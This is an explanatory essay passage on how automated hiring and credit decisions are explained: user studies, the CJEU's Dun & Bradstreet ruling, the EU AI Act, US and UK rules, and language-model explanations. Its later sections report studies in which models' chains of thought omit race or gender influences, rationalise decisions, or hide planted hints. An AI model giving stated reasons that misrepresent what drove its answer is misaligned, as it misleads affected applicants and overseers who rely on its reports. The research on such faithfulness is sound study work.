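The test may exaggerate the problem, because answering "cannot infer" can feel like giving up. But the explanations were accurate, and the researchers had refined them in pilot studies, so an ordinary rejection letter would probably do no better. A minimalist designer therefore has to check both whether applicants understand an explanation and what they wrongly conclude from it. Company X could add a sentence such as "This does not mean that a longer job would have changed the result."

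In everyday settings, Sheh and Monteath are willing to give up truth as well as completeness. If a service robot surprises somebody, they think a plausible explanation that the person will accept may be better than a true one, provided it fits the behaviour the person is likely to see. This may be harmless when the robot has only taken an odd route, but Nora could spend years acting on a plausible falsehood. In their example, the robot went the long way round because Fred told it to last week, which also shows that an explanation from training can be short.

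### Does a fuller explanation overload people?

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender, with explanations on paper. They varied the explanations' soundness and completeness separately. Soundness, which is close to faithfulness, is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes.

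The recommender combined 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations added an overview of how the system had learned from the favourite songs of 15 listeners with similar tastes and 15 with different tastes. This overview included some of what a maximalist wants to know about training data.

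People who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, and they trusted the explanations most. The researchers had expected a medium amount of soundness and completeness to work best. Complete but oversimplified explanations received the three lowest trust scores. People with sound but incomplete explanations understood the system poorly and saw less benefit in the effort.

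Detail still had a drawback. Participants given the most detailed explanations of individual songs looked at the overview only about half as often as those given the simplest ones. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of what it used.

The groups had only four or five members each, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Volunteers in a session of up to two hours are also more patient than most job applicants. If Nora applied for 50 jobs and spent two hours on each explanation, she would need 100 hours.

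Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, used a much larger sample. They told 397 people about applicants whom a lender had refused, and divided them into four groups that received increasing amounts of information. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they had adequate information about the decision (informational fairness) and how trustworthy the system seemed:

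| What the group saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the lender had refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| The factors considered and the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The above, plus a ranking of the factors | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| The above, plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

In the first group, 79% of people felt they needed more information, compared with 22% in the last. Adding the counterfactuals made people feel better informed but did not significantly raise their trust.

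These results are evidence against the idea that people want only one short reason. They don't show that people would welcome the full maximalist explanation, because every explanation was feature-based, the researchers kept the text short to avoid overload, and the participants were judging someone else's refusal. But some participants asked about the design without prompting. In the group that saw only the factors and the applicant's details, 23% wanted to know why the lender had used those factors and not others. Even in the best-informed group, 14% wanted reasons for the choice of factors or their ranking.

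Other studies give more support to the worry about overload. Schoeffer and colleagues cite Kizilcec's 2016 study of trust at three levels of transparency, which concluded that too much or too little transparency can have undesirable effects. Xuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on an algorithm for university admissions. Showing people how the algorithm worked improved their measured understanding but not their sense of understanding it, possibly because there was too much to take in. In Xuan and colleagues' own experiment, half of the participants misjudged a statement whose truth could be determined from the complete model. Nora may well have the same trouble with a loss function.

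### Giving the explanation in layers

A maximalist can reply that nobody has to read everything at once. Company X could begin with the main reason for Nora's rejection and the fact that it predicts length of stay, then let her open a description of the training data, and offer the mathematics to anyone who wants it. Kulesza and colleagues suggested a similar approach after their experiment, in which a concrete explanation of each song would lead to a more abstract account of the system.

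Anik has since tested layering directly. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 people and a tool that recommends real estate. Participants received either a summary or a detailed explanation of the tool's training data, either all at once or in steps. They then rated how demanding the task was and wrote a critique of the tool. Anik assessed the critiques for accuracy, specificity and attention to problems with the data.

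People who saw the detailed explanation in steps wrote the best critiques, and they found the task about as demanding as people who saw only a summary did. People who saw all the detail at once did not write consistently better critiques than those who saw summaries. The experiment therefore supports both the objection and the reply, since detail could overload people, but presenting it in steps largely prevented this. Each group had only about eight people, though, so a few unusually good critics could have made much of the difference, and larger experiments would have to confirm it.

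The maximalist also replies that different people should receive different layers. Anik's participants all had the same role, so the experiment did not test this. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) makes it plausible, because its interviews in high-risk fields found that developers and end users had different priorities for explanations based on training data. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) describes a dashboard that explains both the model and its data to medical experts. Neither study compared layers across roles. A test might give applicants, managers and auditors different parts of the same record, hide a fault in it such as the temporary contracts, and see whether anybody found it.

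Layering also makes the choice of the first layer very important. Anik found that people preferred the summaries, and many applicants would probably stop there. If company X put "your longest job was too short" in the first layer and its choice of target in the fourth, Nora might never learn that she could have got the job under a different target. The complete record would then leave her no better off than a minimalist explanation would.

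### More trust or more accurate trust?

Many of these studies measure how much people trust a system, but Nora benefits from trusting company X's model only if the model deserves her trust. Suppose researchers show some people a sound hiring model and others a model distorted by temporary contracts. If an explanation raises average trust from 3.0 to 3.5 in both groups, people trust the models more but are no better at telling them apart. If trust rises to 3.5 for the sound model and falls to 2.5 for the distorted one, their trust has become more accurate.

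Schoeffer and colleagues could not make this comparison, because all their participants judged the same system. They found that more information raised trust mainly by making people feel better informed. When they controlled for that feeling, extra information slightly lowered trust. Perhaps some of what people learned gave them reasons for doubt. One participant, for example, thought it unfair that the system considered gender at all, and wanted to know how much it had affected the decision.

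Larger studies can have the same limitation. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) uses data from 4,250 people on three kinds of public decision and finds that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer. An authority that wants people to accept its decisions could use this finding even if those decisions are unfair.

The music experiment offers a little evidence about accuracy. People given the oversimplified explanations rightly doubted that these described the system truthfully, but wrongly thought they were incomplete. People's trust in an explanation, as distinct from trust in the recommender, only roughly matched its quality.

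Sometimes a good explanation should lower trust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because the definition of fairness it used differed from theirs. They also cite work by Langer and colleagues on automated job interviews, which suggests that it might make sense to withhold some information from applicants to avoid negative reactions. Doing so may protect an employer's reputation, but applicants often need the information that would upset them in order to object. An explanation has not failed if Nora thinks less of company X after learning that it counted the year she nursed her father as a career gap.

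## What does the law require to be explained, and to whom?

Company X is unlikely to tell Nora voluntarily that it counted a year of nursing as a career gap. Her legal right to find out depends largely on where she lives and how much a person was involved in the decision.

In the European Union, the most useful law for her is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the phrase created a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, decided that it did.

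### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judges call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

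In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. The ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied no more information, and the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough. She challenged the council's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The company had shown CK a score that indicated very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

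The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. Applied to company X's formula, the expert's list would look like this:

| What the expert listed | What Nora would receive | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used | 2 years in her longest job, 6 years of experience, a 1-year gap | Whether anyone had mistyped her details |
| The mathematical formula | The weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 | Whether her details really produce 2.4 |
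| The value given to each factor | +1.0, +1.8 and −0.4 | What each detail contributed |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | Whether 2.0 and 2.9 years earn the same points | Whether a small change would help |
| Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after | Other applicants' scores | Whether the company used this formula for everyone |

The last item was meant to let CK test whether the rest was true. Suppose company X gave Nora the other applicants' details and scores, and one applicant had exactly the same details as Nora but a score of 3.1. Then the company could not be using the formula it had shown her, or at least not for everybody.

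### What the judges decided

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled CK to information of this kind. The judges began with the word "meaningful", which other language versions of the GDPR translate as "useful", "relevant" or "important". They treated these meanings as complementary and then considered the purpose of the right. People are entitled to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU concluded that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation".

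A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used someone's data to reach a result, and the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

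The judges also considered the two conflicting results. If Dun & Bradstreet had reached a good score by equal weighting and a bad one in some other way, it would have to explain the difference.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that no country may decide this in advance.

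The CJEU interprets the law and does not decide the dispute, according to its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Vienna court still had to determine what CK would receive, more than five years after she won a final ruling.

### How much of the ruling is minimalist?

The standard for what CK receives is largely minimalist, because it concerns what one particular person can understand and a counterfactual may satisfy it. Company X could perhaps comply by telling Nora that she would have been hired with 1.2 more years in her longest job, or with 2 more years of experience.

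The duty to explain why two scores differ requires more. If both calculations used the same data, no counterfactual about CK's data could explain the difference. The company would have to describe the calculations themselves and say why it used one for the phone operator and showed CK the other.

The word "principles" may also require a fuller explanation. According to the CJEU, the "logic" of a decision can cover many ways of using personal and other data to reach a result. Nora's lawyer could argue that company X applied the principle of preferring people who stay, and that Nora can't contest her rejection effectively without knowing this. The argument seems strong, because the right exists to help people contest decisions. It would be harder to argue that she needs to know the loss function, unless somebody had shown that a different one would have changed the result. But the judges did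 not mention target variables or training data, and a national court might accept a counterfactual as sufficient.

The ruling does less to help CK check an explanation. She has a right to a copy of her own data, so she can correct a wrong date of birth. But she may again have to rely on an authority or a court to find out if the company misdescribes its formula. This mattered in her case because "equal weighting" was short and easy to understand but apparently did not describe the decision she was contesting.

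Nora also has to show that the GDPR provision covers her. If a manager at company X read her CV and decided for himself, the decision was not fully automated. But in December 2023 the CJEU held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. If company X's managers nearly always follow the model, Nora has a good argument that the decision was automated.

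### A short answer for Nora and a file for the authorities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires two kinds of account, for different readers. The first is for people affected by a decision, under the provision reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The provision applies when a company bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems used in hiring and, as the leasing trade body Leaseurope notes, credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

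Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to describe the system's main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs. The documentation must also describe the training data, including where they came from and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned. This covers most of what Kasirzadeh calls design explanations. For company X, the documentation would have to state that the model predicts length of stay, and should explain why.

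| | Article 86 | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides it | The organisation that uses the system | The developer |
| Who receives it | The person affected | Public authorities |
| What it covers | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Design choices and reasons, the objective, training data, testing |
| Start date for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, with doubts about whom it binds | 2 December 2027 |

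The AI Act therefore largely follows the division between what a company tells people and what it records. But the two duties may fall on different companies. If company X bought its model, it would owe Nora the explanation, but the vendor would have the file. The hiring manager might not know that the model predicts length of stay. Article 13 requires vendors to give their customers instructions, including, where applicable, information that helps explain the outputs, but the EU has postponed this and other provisions.

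Nora cannot demand the Annex IV file, but she can complain to the authority that supervises such systems, and that authority can demand it. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation through this authority when they need it for their work. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, recommends that the person first obtain an explanation, then complain if it suggests that something is wrong.

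For this to work, the explanation has to contain enough to arouse suspicion. Nora would have little reason to complain if she heard only that her longest job was too short. BEUC wants explanations to include the purpose of the system, the data it used and how it used them. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. These are proposals for official guidelines, not law, but the proposal on what explanations should include would give Nora the fact about length of stay.

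Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, asks what it adds to the GDPR after the phone contract case. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited by the GDPR. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection. This last view seems right for decisions like Nora's, since Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It would still apply if a manager considered the model's score along with her CV and then turned her down.

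### Does Article 86 already apply?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, therefore postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duty to prepare the Annex IV documentation.

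Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone, and the amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets that date for every provision without a date of its own. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives that date for the remaining provisions. So the date in the consumer manual that Austria's social affairs ministry published before the amendment (Sozialministerium, 2025) is still correct.

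However, Nora may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a hiring system high-risk does not start until December 2027. She could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes hiring.

A separate rule for older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems in service before Chapter III's starting date only if the design changes significantly after that date. If that date is 2 December 2027, the exemption covers every private hiring system now in use. It would exempt company X from the whole Act, including Article 86, except its list of banned practices. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

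Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the wording of the exemption means Nora probably can't enforce it against a private employer before December 2027. Her lawyer might reasonably object that the sections of Chapter III start on different dates, so it is unclear which one counts. The lawmakers' explanation of the exemption also discusses placing systems on the market and certifying them, not explanations to individuals.

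The exemption could last much longer than that. If company X never changed its model's design significantly, it might never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86. Switching from length of stay to performance ratings would surely be a significant change, but retraining the same model on newer records might not be.

In the meantime, Nora can still use the GDPR. The European Commission has also proposed changes to it, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. EU countries also apply the right to an explanation differently. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, which examines cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU, finds open questions about the right's scope, its content and how to balance it against other interests, and expects the AI Act to raise similar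 ones.

### Up to four reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered or scored. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

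This is close to a pure minimalist rule. If it applied to hiring, company X could send Nora a letter with the words "length of longest job" and "career gap". The letter would not need to tell her how long a job should have lasted or what the company was trying to predict.

The commentary also lets lenders identify the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with everyone who applied or only with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. As with Shapley values, this choice can change the main reason. Compared with all applicants, Nora loses most for her longest job. But if the people who only just passed averaged 2 years in their longest job, 8 years of experience and a 1-year gap, which gives a score of exactly 3, Nora falls short of them only on experience. Company X could then truthfully give either her longest job or her experience as the main reason.

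In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act against many lenders, stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so withdrawing guidance does not remove it.

US federal law has no general equivalent for jobs. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer that rejects someone because of a background report to give that person a copy and tell them how to dispute it. The applicants suing Eightfold argue that its scores are reports of this kind. Even if they win, the Act would help them see and correct what Eightfold holds about them, but it would not require an employer to say why it wanted a high score.

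### Process and outcome in British guidance

In *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, distinguish explanations of a process from explanations of an outcome. A process explanation shows that an organisation designed and used its system responsibly, while an outcome explanation tells a person in plain language why they got a particular result.

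The guidance applies this distinction to six subjects: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. An outcome explanation of the data would show Nora which of her details the model used. A process explanation would show her where company X obtained its training records and how it checked them, which might help somebody find the temporary contracts.

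Unlike Annex IV, the guidance allows for applicants to receive facts about the process. It lets organisations decide which explanations matter most in their circumstances, and it suggests giving explanations in layers. It is therefore closer to the maximalist conception than the American rule is, but a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

British law on automated decisions has changed since 2020. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions, provided that they tell people about significant ones and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO put its existing guidance under review after the Act became law, so companies should check the current version before relying on the details. British courts may take account of the CJEU's ruling in CK but do not have to follow it.

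### Should the law ask why a model was built this way?

Selbst and Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that laws about explanation often address the wrong problem. A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but cannot see why they make sense. A law that makes companies reveal a model's rules helps with inscrutability but may not help people see why the rules make sense.

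Suppose company X's model deducted half a point from anyone who applied after midnight. Nora would understand this rule at once and could avoid the deduction next time by applying at noon. But she still couldn't tell whether the rule reflected something real about late applicants, an accident in the data, or a hidden disadvantage for parents who fill in forms once their children are asleep.

People usually judge rules like this by intuition. They accept a deduction for a criminal record when the job is at a bank, because they can imagine the connection, but object to one for applying late. Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition is unreliable, since people may reject a strange rule that rests on a real pattern or accept a familiar one that hides discrimination. They therefore want the law to require an explanation of the process behind the model as well as the model itself. This would cover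 what its builders were trying to achieve, what alternatives they considered, and why they chose this design. Companies could record their answers as they worked, for instance in an impact assessment.

This supports the maximalist conception whether or not mathematical facts can explain a decision. It concerns what people need to judge a rule, and the company's reason for predicting length of stay helps Nora do that more than her Shapley values do. It is a weaker argument for sending her the entire record, because she would have to take the company's reasons on trust, whereas an auditor could compare them with its data.

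Companies may also invent good reasons after making a choice. If company X chose length of stay only because the figures were easy to obtain, it could still write a persuasive justification based on the cost of staff turnover. A record made at the time of the choice is harder to fake than one written for a lawsuit, and an authority can test some of its claims. For example, if the company wrote that it had tried performance ratings and found them less accurate, it should have the results.

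### Secrets, privacy and cost

Dun & Bradstreet relied on the objection of trade secrecy. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it is commercially valuable because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Company X's exact weights could meet this definition. Its choice of target probably wouldn't, because a competitor would gain little from learning that the company wants staff who stay. So the secrecy objection mostly concerns the parts of the design that Nora needs least.

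The CJEU's solution allows an authority or a court to examine real secrets without publishing them. But the person has to pursue the matter, and few would spend years in court over €10 a month. Some public authorities are not ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in July 2026 that several EU countries had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. Until they do, there may be no authority to read some Annex IV files.

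The privacy objection is strongest against releasing individual records. The expert's list would have given CK other people's scores, and the Vienna court wondered whether the company could replace their names with codes. Codes might not protect Aron, because if few people applied, Nora might recognise him from the length of his jobs. The CJEU would let a court look at such data and decide whether to release all, some or none of it. A summary will often be enough. Company X could tell Nora how many past employees with histories like hers had temporary contracts, without identifying anyone.

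Concerns about cost are harder to answer, and they helped to delay the AI Act's rules. In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council describe the burden on companies as heavier than expected. They also extend an existing concession, so that companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can use a simplified form for their documentation.

A developer's size is a poor guide to how many people its system affects. A firm with 20 employees could sell a hiring model that rejects a million applicants. Small companies do have less money for paperwork, but the cost depends on what the law requires. A law could require every developer to record the target and the reason for choosing it, which is cheap, and require retraining with another target only where an authority has found grounds for suspicion.

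## Does the distinction carry over to language models?

Only a company that has trained a model can retrain it with another target, and company X might not train one. It could instead paste Nora's CV into a language model and ask whether to interview her. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Suppose the model answers: "Do not interview. She has relevant experience, but her short stays in earlier jobs suggest she may leave soon."

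Kasirzadeh limited her argument to deep supervised learning. With a language model, company X has supplied no past cases and the model doesn't predict a stay of 19 months, but it gives a reason with its decision. That reason looks like an ideal minimalist explanation because it is short, it is about Nora, and she can understand it. She still needs to know whether her short stays actually led to the decision.

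### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Researchers can check this text by changing one detail of the input. If the answer changes, that detail affected it and should appear in an accurate chain of thought.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs and varied only signals of race and gender, such as names. They also told the models not to discriminate, which worked when the prompt was simple. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers examined 63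 CVs on which changing the signal flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of them.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. They used one language model to generate factors that might matter and write pairs of applications that differed in a single factor. The researchers counted an influence as unverbalised if it had a statistically significant effect and the model under test cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. In five models, gender met both conditions and moved acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points in favour of women.

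In a test on loan applications, a model's reasoning changed to fit its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

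Mentioning a factor doesn't guarantee honesty either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it mentioned such factors only to dismiss them as irrelevant, and Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as a mention.

Judging by these two studies, Nora's gender is more likely to have helped her than to have hurt her. But the direction of the bias depends on the task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. When the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 CVs, some models still gave men higher salaries, but the adjectives in the models' written rationales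 rarely changed significantly. Someone who compared the rationales would have had little chance of noticing that gender had affected the salaries.

Honesty varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 39.7% of the time in the worst model and 89.9% in the best. In earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had acknowledged such hints as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 as little as 39%. Because exam questions with planted hints differ from hiring decisions, these figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a rejection letter would mislead.

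### The case for believing the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it describes how the model decides. One of the paper's seven datasets resembles company X's problem, since the task is to predict whether an employee is likely to leave soon.

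The researchers showed a second model, the predictor, one case and the first model's answer, and asked it to guess the first model's answer to a similar case. They then repeated this with the first model's explanation included. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the result is the gain of 0.09 divided by the original error rate of 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the results ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, helped less.

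This last finding bears on a disagreement about whether language models can report on themselves at all. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. That argument alone does not easily explain why a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than a stronger external model's do. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

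But they also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five of their predictors guessed wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to drive on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

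These results are compatible with those on hidden bias. If gender changes a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it can still predict nearly all the others. Nora could learn a lot from a statement that the model puts weight on short stays without learning about a smaller influence that the law forbids. An employer that reports only how well its explanations predict decisions would therefore not show a discrimination lawyer whether an illegal factor influenced any of them.

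Most of these experiments used older models. Newer ones may reveal less in their reasoning, because they can do more of the work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Training may make explanations more faithful, however. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful. The models' explanations improved, with signs of improvement on unfamiliar tasks too. But the training examples came from a feature attribution method, so the models could also have learned that method's mistakes.

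### When understanding is too easy

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. This is a problem for any conception that judges an explanation by whether its audience understands it. Older post-hoc methods often failed that test because people misread rankings and charts. People almost always understand a language model's explanation, but they would understand it just as easily if the reason it gave were false.

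Minimalists can rightly reply that an explanation must give the actual reason for the output, so a false one was never adequate. But then they can't find out whether an explanation is adequate by asking Nora, and somebody has to run the model again. The old objection that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations is also more serious for language models, because an analyst who uses LIME can at least measure how closely the simple model matches the black box, while a sentence about short stays comes with no such figure.

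Asking for reasons can change the decision. When Karvonen and Marks gave three commercial models a description of Meta and asked for only a yes or no, interview rates differed between races by 6 to 9 percentage points. When the models had to reason first, there was no measurable difference, but the gap returned once the instruction about the top 10% was added. Suppose company X asks only for a yes or no, then requests a reason after Nora complains. That reason comes from a second run, in which the model might have decided to interview her.

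The company can test the stated reason on Nora's own CV. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one new run isn't enough. If the model recommends an interview in 40 of 100 runs with her real CV, and in 85 of 100 when her longest job lasts five years instead of two, her short stay clearly mattered. If it recommends an interview in 44 of 100 runs when her CV has a man's name, the difference of four could easily be chance. Detecting an influence that small takes many runs, and usually many applicants, so Nora is unlikely to find it by herself.

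Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their approach would suit the hiring manager, who can read "she may leave soon", look at the CV and disagree. It would help Nora less, because she wants to know what to change.

### Who can explain which part?

For its old model, company X chose one target variable, one set of records and one loss function. A language model goes through several stages, and different organisations control them.

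In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Knowing this target variable is almost useless to Nora, although the target variable was the most useful design fact in the hospital case. In later training, the developer adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer or that follow written rules. Finally, company X writes a prompt, such as "Recommend only applicants who are likely to stay for at least two years."

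The company's preference for people who stay is therefore stated in a plain English sentence, which Nora could understand immediately, rather than built in through training. The company could also test the sentence's effect in minutes by replacing "stay for at least two years" with "perform well" and submitting her CV again, whereas the old model needed retraining. For this part of the design, language models make the maximalist's demands much easier to meet.

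Reading a prompt doesn't show how a model will decide, though, as reading a formula would. The prompts that Karvonen and Marks used included an instruction not to discriminate, but the models' decisions still depended on race and gender. Only repeated testing can show whether a model does what the company asked. A reader also can't always tell which words in a prompt affect the decisions. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were causing the differences, but the differences remained about as large when they removed those phrases.

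Here is roughly how the duty to explain divides:

| Part of the design | Who chose it | Who could test its effect on Nora's result | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Developer | Developer, at great expense | A summary; for a few open models, the text itself |
| Later training | Developer | Developer | The rules, from some developers; rarely the ratings |
| Prompt | Company X | Company X, in minutes | Nothing, unless the company discloses it |
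| Choice of this model | Company X | Company X, by trying another model | Often nothing |

The EU's AI Act follows a similar division. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to inform companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. From December 2027, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use such as hiring will count as that system's provider under Article 25. Company X could then have to give the authorities a full technical file on a model whose training it knows about only from a summary.

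Developers also publish system cards, long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations the company carried out before releasing the model. The results can help company X decide whether to use the model, but they are not reasons for a design, and a general evaluation can't cover company X's prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish the rules they want their models to follow.

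Whether to believe a model's stated reasons depends partly on how the developer trained the model. If a developer rewarded reasoning that looked fair, the model might learn to write fair-looking reasoning without deciding any differently. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to clarify that it still refrained from training on the model's chain of thought. Even if a minimalist gives Nora only the model's stated reason, she or someone she trusts still needs to know whether the developer trained on its chain of thought.

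### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes and which internal parts do the computing. Karvonen and Marks used a technique from this field to remove the bias that their prompts had not prevented.

As a network reads a CV, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for many short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders. They averaged the numbers for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result. This gave them a direction, u, along which the activations for the two groups differed. Whenever the network processed a new CV, they moved its activations, v, to the midpoint b between the groups:

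v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose texts about women average 5 along the gender direction and texts about men average 1, so the midpoint is 3. If Nora's CV measures 4.6, the edit subtracts 1.6. If the same CV with a man's name measures 1.2, the edit adds 1.8. Both now measure 3, and the rest of the network's representation of the applicant stays the same.

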